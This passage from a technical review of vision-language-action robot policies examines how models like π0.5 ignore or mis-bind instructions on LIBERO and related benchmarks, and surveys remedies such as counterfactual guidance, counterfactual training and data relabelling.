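The method requires about 20% more computation per training step but far fewer steps. On a table-clearing task, π0 took 7.5 times as many to reach similar performance. Robots using the new method also followed instructions better than those using π0. On DROID, a public set of robot tasks, the advantage is less certain: the new method scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each ±0.09. Other developers have since adopted the method. *LabVLA* (2026) uses it for laboratory robots, where robot training could otherwise weaken the model's recognition of rare instruments.

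Training on web data alongside robot data is the older remedy, and the evidence on it conflicts. It helped the larger RT-2. In experiments by Driess and colleagues, it mattered most when a robot had to put away objects it hadn't seen in training, and it improved how well the robot followed instructions even when the gradient wasn't blocked. But *TwinBrainVLA* finds that an equal mixture of robot data and questions about pictures did not prevent the collapse of visual understanding, and π0.5, which was also trained on web data, scored only 8.2% on questions about photographs. The results may conflict partly because the studies measure different things. Web data can help a robot choose the right object without preserving its ability to answer questions in sentences. The studies also use different kinds and proportions of web data.

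Another approach is to make robot training disturb the VLM less. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes VLM2VLA, a model trained on robot actions written in words by adjusting only a small set of added weights. It answered questions about pictures nearly as well after this training as before. Its developers attribute this mainly to training so few weights, and argue that preserving the VLM's knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for a generalist robot.

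Aissi and colleagues repair a model after training. They subtract the VLM's weights from the VLA's to find what robot training changed, split the difference into components, and learn a number between 0 and 1 for how much of each component to keep. The merged version of π0.5 recovered most of the lost ability to answer questions. Its success on robot tasks barely changed, so the recovered knowledge seems to have made little difference to them. However, LIBERO's instructions rarely require outside knowledge, so a better test would be to ask a robot running the merged model for the extinct animal.

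A robot may know which object is the right one and still not act on that knowledge. Driess and colleagues call their model's language following "still far from perfect" and suspect that correlations in the training data sometimes lead it to ignore the instruction. Insulating the VLM doesn't remove those correlations, so the model could still learn the habit rule.

### The four questions for vision-language-action models

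The robot receives a sentence from the user and images of the scene from its cameras. It learns which objects the nouns refer to largely from web pictures and text, as long as robot training preserves that knowledge, and it learns what the verbs require the arm to do from demonstrations. Some systems also have a high-level model that turns a broad request like "I'm hungry" into a specific task.

Behavior cloning involves no check for success, whether the actions are tokens or the output of flow matching. In the evaluations, the researchers decide what counts as success, and they sometimes have to go by what an instruction was meant to say rather than its exact wording. One RT-2 test instruction, in French, asks for green "frites" (fries), but the researchers presumably meant the green bag of chips used in other tests.

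Even when the nouns in an instruction are clear, much of the task can remain unspecified, including how to grip the object, how close counts as "near", and which of several snacks would suit a hungry person. The model learns these details from the demonstrations, and where the demonstrators differed, the result is left to chance. π0.7, a later model from Physical Intelligence, lets the user specify some of these details with additional inputs.

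## Robot policies that act on the scene and ignore the instruction

A vision-language-action model (VLA) can recognize a bowl and still ignore the instruction, repeating whatever movement people usually made at that table in the training demonstrations. Researchers have found this shortcut in VLAs that score above 90% on LIBERO, one of the most widely used simulated benchmarks.

### How a policy can pass LIBERO without instructions

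Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed the *LIBERO* benchmark to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks one after another and should keep what it learned before. It has 130 tasks, each with an instruction and 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm. The simulator counts a task as done when the scene meets a logical condition, such as On(bowl, plate). VLA developers generally use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten, and test a policy on the same tasks it trained on, with the objects in almost the same places.

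In a pilot study, *LangForce* trained one VLA on these suites normally and another with the instructions masked. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead took a π0.5 model trained with instructions and removed them only for the test. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Suite | What differs among the ten tasks | Trained with instructions | Trained without | π0.5, instructions removed for the test |
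|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | which of two identical bowls goes on the plate | 97.8 | 90.2 | 68.2 |
| Object | which object goes in the basket | 98.8 | 99.6 | 56.6 |
| Long | longer tasks | 92.0 | 86.0 | 71.6 |
| Goal | what to do with the same objects in the same places | 97.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 |

In the first three suites, each scene has only one task, so a policy can identify the task from the image alone. The Goal suite has ten tasks in one scene, so without the instruction a policy should pick the right one about one time in ten.

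Without instructions, a policy could therefore average at most about 78% over the four suites. To score above 90%, a policy has to use the instruction, but only as a label to tell ten familiar tasks apart. Liu and colleagues had already found in 2023 that their policies did no better with full task descriptions than with task numbers.

Policies need the instruction even less in RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchens. On 24 of its tasks, the policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the policy trained with them.

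*LangForce* explains these results with an inequality:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ once the picture v is known. I(ℓ; a | v) measures how much knowing the action a would reduce that uncertainty, or equally, how much knowing the instruction would reduce uncertainty about the action given the picture. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero, and the data don't link the words to the movement. With two equally common instructions, it is log 2, or 0.69, which is also the lowest possible loss for a policy that ignores the instruction in the bowl example. With ten, as in the Goal suite, it is 2.3.

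Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, reached 91.7% on the four suites without training a policy. Their program stores about 137,000 moments from the demonstrations. At each step it finds the 13 stored moments most like the present one, comparing the images, the arm's position and the instruction, among other things, and blends the movements that followed them. Its score fell by 27.1 percentage points when it ignored the instruction. π0.5 scored 97.7% in the same evaluation. That doesn't prove that π0.5 works by lookup, but all eight VLAs measured in the paper produced actions closer to a recorded movement than those in fresh human demonstrations of the same task. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) likewise attributes scores above 90% largely to rote memorization.

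### A different request in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues built a counterfactual test called LIBERO-CF. They kept LIBERO's layouts but instructed the robot to do a different task that was possible in the same scene, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. They recorded whether the robot completed the new task or the one it had learned in that scene.

| Policy | Completed the requested task | Completed the original task instead |
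|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

To test whether the new tasks were too hard, Fang and colleagues removed the original task's object from 15 of the scenes and gave the same instructions again. π0.5's success rate rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, so in many of the failed attempts the robot could do what the user asked but went for the familiar object. The remaining failures must have other causes, such as a grasp it hadn't practiced.

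*LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) added 59 tasks to LIBERO's existing scenes without changing the layouts, and grouped them by which part of the instruction changed. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. On the new tasks, its success rate was 29.3% when the instruction named a different object, 31.7% when it called for opening a drawer, and 11.0% when it described the other of two identical bowls.

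When only the destination changed, for example from the plate to the stove, π0.5 failed in all 260 attempts. These tasks begin with the same grasp as the original ones. Perhaps π0.5 failed because the demonstrations always continued in the same way once the arm held the usual bowl.

### Instructions that contradict the scene

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration*, gave policies instructions that nobody could carry out. Their benchmark, ICBench, takes 30 LIBERO tasks and changes a word or two. It may ask for a white bowl when the only bowls are black, add a wrong color to the destination, do both, or replace "on the cabinet" with "under the cabinet". Each version gets 50 attempts, and the score is

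LGS = success with the normal instruction − success with the contradictory one

where success always means completing the original task. A policy that refused every impossible request would have an LGS close to 100, and one that paid no attention to the change would have an LGS near 0. On the Spatial suite, π0.5 completed the original task 97.4% of the time with the normal instruction and 96.2% with the wrong bowl color, for an LGS of 1.2. Across all suites and all four kinds of contradiction, its success rate stayed between 88.2% and 97.8%.

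Zhang and colleagues are too strict in treating every such success as a failure to use language. Someone who asks for the white bowl when there are only black ones may have misspoken, and a helpful person might bring a black one. LIBERO's demonstrations also never show the arm declining a request.

On the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded only 10.2% of the time without an instruction, but 93.6% of the time when the instruction contained an impossible spatial relation. It must be using the instruction to choose among the suite's ten tasks. But the difference between "on" and "under" hardly affects it, so the instruction works as a rough label for the nearest familiar task.

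### Words for position and words for color

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test in which a robot must grasp one of two objects, which the instruction identifies by position or by color. The test combines instructions and layouts in ways that training did not, although the policies had seen all the objects and positions before. The table shows how often each policy grasped the correct object, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

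| Policy | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

Being-H0.5 often took the upper object whatever the instruction was. The red object was on top here, so its 95% score for "red" is little evidence that it understands colors. It would have scored nearly perfectly on a test that used only "top" and "red".

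GR00T-N1.6, a VLA from Nvidia, responds to color words but chooses the wrong movement. It scored 5%, while a policy that ignored the words would be right about half the time. In training, "red" had been paired with a downward movement, and the policy moved down even when the red object was at the top. Making it pay more attention to language wouldn't fix this.

### Amplifying the effect of the instruction

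Fang and colleagues' remedy, Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), compares two predictions for the same picture, one with the instruction and one without:

a_CAG = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without)

With ω = 1 + λ, this has the same form as SIMA's guidance rule, but it acts on complete movements instead of scores for key presses. Suppose the familiar bowl is on the left and the user asks for a cup on the right. The policy would move the hand 4 cm to the left without the instruction and 1 cm to the left with it. The instruction shifts the movement 3 cm to the right, which isn't enough to change its direction. If ω is 1.5, the result is −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, so the hand moves 0.5 cm to the right.

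The prediction without an instruction can come from the same VLA, with the sentence left out, or from a second policy trained only on images and actions. On LIBERO-CF, using the same VLA raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 16.8%, and using a second policy raised it to 21.7%. With the second policy, the robot completed the original task less often, in 36.2% of attempts instead of 60.9%. On a real arm, success rose by an average of 17.2 percentage points. Each prediction takes about 130 milliseconds instead of 80, and a second policy nearly doubles the memory needed.

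Even so, π0.5 still failed at almost four out of five requests in LIBERO-CF. Guidance can't supply a skill the policy lacks, and a large ω makes the movements inaccurate. Guidance also has little to amplify if the instruction barely changes the prediction, which may be why OpenVLA-OFT reached only 2.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also shift the network's attention toward the words of the instruction while the policy runs. When instructions in the Goal suite described impossible spatial relations, this cut the rate at which π0 completed the original task from 76.4% to 36.4%. The rate for π0.5 rose slightly, from 93.6% to 96.2%.

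### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

*LangForce* changes the training instead. It starts from Bayes' rule:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) · p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The first factor, p(a | v), is the habit, meaning the probability of an action given only the scene. The fraction, p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v), is how many times more probable the instruction becomes once the action is known. If a scene has two equally common tasks, p(ℓ | v) is 0.5 for each instruction. Reaching for the cup makes "pick up the cup" almost certain, so the fraction is close to 2, and the instruction roughly doubles the probability of that reach. In a scene with only one task, the fraction is 1, so the policy is identical to the habit.

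The model gets 64 extra tokens that collect the information the action network needs. Because the model processes its input in order, these tokens can use only the picture when placed before the instruction, but can use both the picture and the instruction when placed after it. Training uses both placements, and an added loss term rewards the model when the tokens make the instruction easier to predict than the picture alone does. The robot uses only the placement after the instruction, so it runs no slower.

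The method raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark that differs visibly from the training data, and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. When controlling a real arm that had to pick out the right vegetable, the model succeeded in 97 of 120 trials with the method and 71 without it.

The inequality still applies, however. If every scene in the data has only one task, no extra loss term can recover a link between words and movements that the data don't contain. The method can make better use of scenes with several tasks and help preserve what the VLM had already learned. *LangForce* recommends collecting more data in ambiguous scenes as the long-term solution.

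Stronger dependence on language can also make a policy worse at handling changes in object positions. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared policies on LIBERO-PRO, which either names a different object in a familiar scene or keeps the instruction and swaps the objects' positions. When the Spatial suite's instructions named a different object, LangForce succeeded 48% of the time and π0.5 only 1%. When the objects in the Goal suite changed places, LangForce succeeded only 4% of the time and π0.5 38%. Xu and colleagues suspect that LangForce depends so much on the instruction that it neglects the objects' positions.

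### Adding the instructions that nobody gave

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, give each picture more than one instruction without recording any new demonstrations. For a mobile robot, their method works as follows:

1. A program divides each recording at points where the robot could have done something else, such as the start of a turn.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks at the picture from that moment and proposes another instruction, such as "turn right at the orange table", with a simple command that goes with it, such as "turn right".
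3. A small policy that has learned only these simple commands generates the movement.
4. The researchers add the new instruction and movement to the dataset as an alternative ending.

Like the added rows in the bowl example, these endings raise H(ℓ | v), the limit on how much the words can matter.

Glossop and colleagues tested the method on 27 navigation instructions in offices, a kitchen and a park, and on six tasks with a robot arm. It roughly doubled the success rate in both settings. On the arm tasks, the improvement appeared only when the scene contained other objects the robot could plausibly have picked up. With a single plausible target, the ordinary VLA did about as well.

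Human judges found only about 70% of CAST's alternative instructions and 60% of its descriptions of the original recordings correct. Many errors were about how the robot moved relative to its surroundings, such as describing it as following a path that it actually left. The data also include no new images of what the robot would see if it turned the other way. CAST makes the policy depend more on the instruction, but the policy also learns some of Gemini's mistakes about what phrases like "along the path" mean.

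### Small models and narrow data

Most of these policies have at most a few billion parameters, and researchers had fine-tuned them (trained them further) on a narrow set of demonstrations. For LIBERO, the set contained fewer than 2,000 recordings of 40 tasks. Arguably, such tests mainly show what narrow fine-tuning does to a policy and are much weaker evidence about generalist robots trained on broad data.

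The experiments support the part of this reply about data. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 for a real arm with 20 demonstrations of one main task per scene. The fine-tuned model could still pick up a cube in 50% of trials and a basketball in 60%, though neither object appeared in the fine-tuning data. In four of its five failures with the cube, it did something other than the instructed task. Adding a little variety to the demonstrations also helped. With no demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket, the robot failed all ten trials, and with two demonstrations it succeeded in eight.

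Adding data helped less for Hou and Zhao. Demonstrations of a single new task raised success on it from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorization. With five new tasks, success reached 28%, but it fell to 4% when they mixed in the 40 original tasks. They interpret this as a fundamental limitation of current VLAs, which seems premature because they trained only a small set of added weights on a single graphics card.

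Model size is a weaker explanation. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) repeated Xing and colleagues' simulated test with several VLAs. Each training task in the test has its own camera position. SmolVLA never followed the camera cue, but π0, a much larger model, did. When SmolVLA's VLM was replaced with PaliGemma, the one in π0, it became highly susceptible to the shortcut. So the choice of VLM matters, and a larger one isn't necessarily safer. Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, often eliminated the shortcut. It trains a classifier to identify the task from the visual features and adjusts those features to make this harder, so that the instruction becomes the more reliable clue.

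Other work from 2026 shows that policies can get better at following unfamiliar instructions. In APT, Xu and colleagues first train the action expert on images and movements without instructions, keeping the VLM frozen, then add the instructions and train the whole model. Because the expert can already move sensibly by then, its corrections to the VLM do less harm. In a simulated pick-and-place test with random layouts, this first stage raised success with unseen objects from 56% to 84%. APT still failed most attempts on LIBERO-PRO, averaging 27% success, compared with 14% for LangForce and 11% for π0.5.

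Reworded instructions pose a separate difficulty, because the task stays the same. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents a method that encodes the instruction with a separate language model that receives no images, then retrains the action expert. According to a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *反击VLA中「L」无用论* (2026), this raised SmolVLA's success on reworded instructions from 4.47% to 49.12%, without any reworded instructions in training. π0.5, which had much broader earlier training, improved only from 73.60% to 75.59%. Its high starting point is further evidence that broad data help. π0.7's reversed tasks are a more demanding test, because a policy can recognize many phrasings of a familiar task and still fail when asked to do a different one.

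### The four questions for policies trained on LIBERO

In three of the four suites, the scene already identifies the task, even though the user also gives an instruction. The fine-tuning data link different instructions to different movements only where one scene has several tasks. Elsewhere, any such link has to come from earlier training or, with a method like CAST, from another model's labels.

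During evaluation, a program checks where the objects end up, but that can't show whether the instruction influenced the robot. LIBERO-CF and LangGap test for this influence by instructing the robot to do something other than the usual task.

A high score on the original tasks doesn't show what the robot will do when a user first asks for something unusual in a familiar place. If people put the bowl on the plate in every demonstration, the data don't show whether they did so because of the instruction or because no one recorded any other task in that scene.

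## Instructions that call up a memorized movement

A policy can depend heavily on its instruction and still do the wrong thing. The left rule from the bowl example uses the words but not the bowl's position. Two studies from late 2026 found similar behavior in π0.5 and other VLAs fine-tuned on LIBERO. The instruction often selects a movement from training, and the arm makes that movement even when the object is elsewhere or the request has changed.

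### A stricter version of LIBERO

Both studies use *LIBERO-PRO*, a version of LIBERO. The original tests nearly repeat the training tasks, but LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. In one example, the bottle of salad dressing is missing, and the arm closes its gripper where the bottle used to stand. In another, a policy can put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but fails when one instruction combines the two.

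Chen and colleagues describe a fault in the released test software, which takes the instruction from the name of the task's file. In the tests with new tasks, the file names still had the old wording, so policies received the original instruction but were scored on the new task. A policy that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. With the fault corrected, π0.5 succeeds in 53.0% of attempts at new tasks in the Spatial suite. Xu and colleagues had reported 1% for π0.5 on that kind of test in *APT*, a figure that may partly reflect the same fault.

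The table shows π0.5's success rates in percent after the correction.

| Suite | Original test | Instruction reworded | Objects look different | Positions swapped | New task in the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 53.0 |
| Object | 98.6 | 99.0 | 94.4 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| Goal | 96.4 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| Long | 91.8 | 90.8 | 66.8 | 9.4 | 17.0 |

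π0.5 mostly does well with reworded instructions or recolored objects, which leave the old movement correct. Its success rate falls sharply when objects swap positions or the instruction asks for something else, which requires a different movement. The new tasks are feasible, since a scripted program that read the instruction and knew every object's position completed 90 of 100 of them in the Object suite, where π0.5 completed 11.0%.

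### What the arm does instead

A success rate doesn't show what the robot did when it failed, so Chen and colleagues watched π0.5 in 381 further attempts with a changed instruction or scene. They compared each attempt with the original task, the requested task and the other tasks in the training data.

π0.5 repeated the original task in 52% of the attempts, carried out a different task from training in 15%, and joined pieces of familiar tasks together in 1%. Familiar behavior therefore made up 69% of the attempts, after rounding. The policy did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27%, and moved with no recognizable plan in only 4%. If anything, the 69% understates the policy's reliance on familiar behavior, because 90 of the attempts involved changes so mild that the familiar movement could still be right. Without those attempts, the share is 87%. A second annotator labeled 117 of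 the attempts and agreed 91% of the time on whether the behavior was familiar or correct.

The attempts that ended in a different training task are the most informative because they show that the instruction affected what the policy did, even though the policy didn't carry it out. When several parts of a Goal-suite instruction changed at once, π0.5 switched to another training task in 21 of 30 attempts. A policy that ignored its instruction would have stayed with the task that belongs to the scene.

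Camera images guided the hand, rather than fixed coordinates, but only after the policy had settled on a familiar target. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 attempts. They then put a different object in the target's usual spot and moved that object by 10 cm. In all nine attempts, the arm adjusted smoothly to the new position and picked up the wrong object.

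Chen and colleagues call this pattern instruction-action binding. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7, which has a different design, behaved similarly, with 73% familiar behavior and 14% correct. The researchers also replaced π0.5's internal representation of the picture and instruction at every step with one computed at the start of another task, while leaving the real scene unchanged. The hand ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. The robot never completed the other task, which is unsurprising because the inserted representation did not change as the arm moved. The experiment shows that this representation affects the choice of target, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because the representation also includes the picture.

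### Why a lookup fits the training data

Let T be the task that a demonstration shows. H(T | ℓ) is the uncertainty about the task given the instruction ℓ, and H(T | s) is the uncertainty given the scene s. In LIBERO each task has its own sentence, so H(T | ℓ) is close to zero. H(T | s) is also close to zero in every suite except Goal, which is why the habit rule can work in the other three.

A low H(T | ℓ) is no fault in itself, since a good instruction ought to identify the task. It becomes a problem when people also perform each task with nearly the same movement every time, because the sentence then identifies the movement as well. Chen and colleagues contrast two idealized policies that fit such data:

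π_grounded(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | g(s, r(ℓ)))

π_lookup(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ))

In the grounded policy, r(ℓ) is what the words refer to, and g finds it in the current scene. In the lookup, k(ℓ) is the training instruction most similar to ℓ, and the policy makes the movement paired with it. If someone asks for a plate on the cabinet and the nearest training instruction is about a bowl on the cabinet, a lookup moves the bowl, as π0.5 did in one of the tests.

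π0.5 learns by flow matching, so it predicts ω − a, the difference between noise and a recorded action. Because the loss is a squared error, the best possible prediction is an average:

f*(a_τ, s, ℓ) = E[ ω − a | a_τ, s, ℓ ] ≈ E[ ω − a | a_τ, k(ℓ) ]

Here a_τ is the mixture of the two that the network receives as input. The approximation holds if the instruction alone nearly determines the recorded action. The scene then barely improves the best prediction, so a network that looks up a memorized movement from the instruction has almost the same loss as a grounded one.

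Suppose every demonstration of "pick up the soup" has the value 0.6 for some joint. If the noise is −0.4, the correct prediction is −0.4 − 0.6 = −1.0 whatever the picture shows, and a lookup that uses only the instruction and the noise can learn this. Suppose instead that half the demonstrations come from a mirrored scene in which the value is −0.6. At the first step the mixture is pure noise, so it contains no information about the action. The correct prediction is −1.0 in one scene and 0.2 in the other. The lookup's best prediction is the average, −0.4, which has a squared error of 0.36 in both scenes. A policy that uses the picture can reduce the error to zero.

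Real policies lie between the two formulas. LIBERO's demonstrations include small shifts in position, which is presumably why π0.5 can follow an object that has moved 10 cm.

### More of the same data

If the argument about the loss is right, adding demonstrations of the same kind shouldn't help. Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on 25%, 50% and 100% of LIBERO's demonstrations, using the same number of training steps each time. In every suite and at every amount, success with swapped positions or new tasks stayed at least 34 points below success on the original test. In the Object suite, success with swapped positions fell from 39.6% with a quarter of the data to 23.8% with all of it. They did only one training run for each amount, so the drop may be noise, but the results show no sign of the gap closing.

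A reward for completing the original tasks did no better. The researchers put the trained model through 40 rounds of reinforcement learning with LIBERO's usual scenes and instructions. Its success rate on every test with swapped positions or a new task stayed within 4 points of its starting value. In an unchanged scene, an attempt earns the same reward whether the policy found the object or only went to the object's usual place, so the reward, like the imitation loss, can't distinguish these rules.

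### The same instruction in a mirrored scene

Their remedy, Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), adds demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement. In simulation, a program takes an existing demonstration, mirrors or shifts the scene, transforms the path of the hand to match, and replays it. It keeps the result only if the replay completes the task. Training then puts each demonstration and its counterpart into the same update:

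L_ECT = E[ L(s, ℓ, a) + L(s′, ℓ, a′) ]

L is the ordinary imitation loss, s′ is the changed scene and a′ is the movement it requires. The instruction ℓ is the same in both terms, so a policy that looks up a memorized movement from ℓ alone can't make both terms small.

With the number of steps and examples per update held equal, ECT raised π0.5's average success on swapped positions from 36% to 59%. Most of the gain came from the new data. Training on matched pairs added 2 to 5 points in three of the suites and nothing in the Object suite. Average success on new tasks rose from 21% to 28%, although ECT never pairs one scene with two instructions.

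The test on a real arm is more striking because it holds the amount of data fixed. The researchers recorded 400 demonstrations of putting four objects into a box, all in one layout, and another 400 spread over four layouts. They then moved the objects and the box to positions that appeared in neither set. The policy trained on one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, while the policy trained on four succeeded in 30, or in 35 when training also paired the demonstrations. In the original layout, the single-layout policy did slightly better, succeeding in 40 of 40 trials against 37.

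### A mirror image that made things worse

Chen and colleagues' first construction for the Object suite failed. They mirrored the scenes front to back, which changes where the arm has to reach, and success on the original test fell from 94% to 24%.

The front-back mirror leaves the most noticeable objects in roughly the same parts of the image, so the policy got two nearly identical images with the same instruction but different movements to imitate. A lookup no longer worked, but the images gave little help in choosing between the movements. As in the bowl example, the policy could only split its probability between the two, except that here the missing information was in the image.

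Mirroring the scene left to right, which visibly rearranges the picture, kept success on the original test at 93%. Adding a sideways or lengthwise shift can also preserve that success, and a front-back mirror combined with a shift reached 97%. None of these small trial runs did well with swapped positions. The best reached 12%, and it had lost most of its ability on the original test. Visible differences make the extra data learnable, but the larger gains came only when the researchers trained on all four suites together.

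Because of this failure, collecting varied data won't always help. A demonstration eliminates a wrong rule only if it requires a different action from the one the rule would produce, and the policy has some way to tell which action is right. In a household, the information it needs might be behind the robot, or in something the user said an hour ago. Recording demonstrations in more homes would then add conflicting examples without the information needed to choose between them.

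### Three places where the gripper could close

Chen and colleagues show which behavior the instruction selects, but not whether the policy still encodes where the named object is. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this question in six VLAs.

Swapping two objects can't by itself distinguish the habit rule from a lookup. If the soup and the butter swap places and the arm goes to the soup's old spot, it may be following either the scene or the word "soup". So the researchers also left a scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it, one that had stood somewhere else in its own training demonstrations. The gripper could then first close at any of three places, and the table shows the percentage for each place under each policy.

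| Policy | Where this scene's usual target stands | Where the requested object stood in training | On the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly follow the habit rule. The three π models mostly follow the left rule and go where the named object used to be. A test that recorded only success would have scored all six models at or near zero without showing this difference, even though the two faults require different data to fix.

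When the researchers swapped the objects but kept the instruction, π0.5 closed on the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts, while the other five policies never did. This suggests that π0.5 retained some ability to find things by name.

The models' attention weights support this. In a transformer, these weights determine how much each token draws on every other token. In PaliGemma, the VLM underlying all three π models, the words "wine bottle" draw on the part of the image that shows the bottle, even after the bottle moves. Of the three, only π0.5 retains this pattern. Across nine objects, its attention from the object's name to the moved object was 6.4 times the average for the image, while in π0 and π0-FAST it was close to the average.

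### Two routes from the words to the arm

The instruction can influence π0.5's movements by two routes. The network's image representations can attend to the instruction, and the action expert then attends to them. The action expert can also attend to the instruction directly. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time by setting its attention weights to zero. They counted how often the gripper first closed on the moved object, excluding cases where that object ended up in another object's usual place.

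This happened in 29 of 200 attempts with both routes open, in 64 with the direct route blocked, and in none with the route through the image blocked. The same instruction was thus directing the arm toward the object through the image and toward the object's old place through the direct route. In π0, the arm never reached for the moved object when either route was blocked.

With the objects in their usual places, π0.5 reached the correct one in 199 of 200 attempts even when the direct route was blocked. Both routes lead to the same spot in that arrangement, so training gave the network no reason to prefer either. π0.5 seems to have learned a version of both the object rule and the left rule, and which one it follows depends on the scene. The discussion of shortcuts so far has treated the two rules as alternatives that training chooses between.

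The researchers turned the diagnosis into a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG). At each step of generating an action, the expert proposes a change v. PSG computes the proposal twice more, with one route blocked each time, and takes the differences:

v_g = v − v[the image can't read the object names]

v_d = v − v[the actions can't read the instruction]

v_PSG = v + 5 v_g − v_d

Suppose an object has moved from the left to the right, and positive numbers mean right. The expert proposes −1.0. Without the route through the image it would propose −1.2, so v_g is 0.2. Without the direct route it would propose 0.1, so v_d is −1.1. PSG gives −1.0 + 5 × 0.2 + 1.1 = 1.1, so the hand goes right. CAG instead amplifies the effect of the whole instruction. If the expert would propose −0.2 without any instruction, CAG at its recommended strength gives −0.2 + 1.5 × (−1.0 + 0.2) = −1.4, so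 the hand goes further left. Something similar happened with the alphabet soup, where CAG cut the number of correct reaches from 21 to 5 out of 50.

On the Object suite with swapped positions, PSG raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% without any training or outside information about where the objects were. With CAG, the success rate was 16.4%. A repeat with different random noise gave 17.2% without PSG and 39.2% with it. Some of the test episodes were also used to choose the weight of 5, but on episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with those, PSG still raised success from 13.9% to 28.2%. On the original LIBERO tasks, PSG lowered success by 1.5 percentage points.

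Because PSG changes no weights, the additional successes must come from skills that π0.5 already had. That answers one objection to tests with moved objects, that the arm may simply be unable to grasp in unfamiliar places. But PSG can only amplify grounding that already exists. π0.5's attention doesn't single out the barbecue sauce when the instruction names it, and PSG added no reaches in that case. π0 failed every attempt with PSG. All the experiments ran in simulation with one type of arm.

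### Which kind of diversity narrows the possibilities

Researchers usually measure a robot dataset by its size or by the number of objects and places in it. These results suggest instead counting how often two rules that fit the rest of the data disagree about what to do next. ECT supplies cases that rule out a lookup, and CAST's relabeled recordings supply cases that rule out a habit. A dataset can have many cases of one kind and almost none of the other.

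The failures that remain after ECT fit this account well. Every task in the Spatial suite involves moving the same black bowl. When the instruction named a new destination, π0.5 put the bowl in the old one in 3 of 30 attempts after ECT, down from 29 before. When the instruction named a different object, it still usually picked up the bowl. The training data showed destinations in several places, so the policy had to find them, but in that suite it could pick up the right object without using the word "bowl".

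*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a larger successor to LIBERO-PRO, found similarly uneven gains. It fine-tuned π0.5 on eight tasks under changed conditions, using ten recordings of each, and then tested the policy on other tasks. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with an obstacle in the arm's path, but only from 61.9% to 68.8% with objects in new positions and from 8.1% to 20.8% with a displaced camera. A few demonstrations can teach a policy to avoid obstacles in general, but other changes need more data or a different kind of data.

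Still, not every case needs its own demonstration. Four layouts were enough for the real arm to handle positions that appeared in none of them, and it also succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with an unfamiliar white coffee can in unfamiliar positions. Once the data rule out the lookup, finding the object is apparently the easiest rule left to learn. It is hard to know in advance which wrong rules the data still permit. Chen and colleagues found the lookup by testing for it, and only later probes revealed the black bowl's special status.

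### Beyond fine-tuned benchmark models

Both studies used policies fine-tuned on narrow sets of tasks, and Chen and colleagues state that generalist use without such fine-tuning remains untested. The problem may well be smaller in generalist use. In data from many homes, the instruction "pick up the cup" appears with cups on tables, shelves and draining boards, so no single movement works for all of them.

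CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, is an intermediate case. Its three training scenes have the same drawer, slider, switch and button in different places, so the original data pair one instruction with several movements. In a fourth scene, π0.5 with ordinary training completed the first task in 89% of sequences and all five tasks in 58%. Presenting the same demonstrations in matched pairs raised the five-task figure to 76%, which suggests that ordinary training had only partly used a helpful distinction already in the data.

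Evidence from models not yet fine-tuned on LIBERO is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that after broad robot training, π0.5's base model still connected names to moved objects about as well as PaliGemma. This supports the optimistic view, but the base models of π0 and π0-FAST had also been through robot pretraining and had lost this ability. Broad training alone evidently doesn't guarantee grounding. π0.5's training on web data may have helped preserve it, though the study doesn't test the cause.

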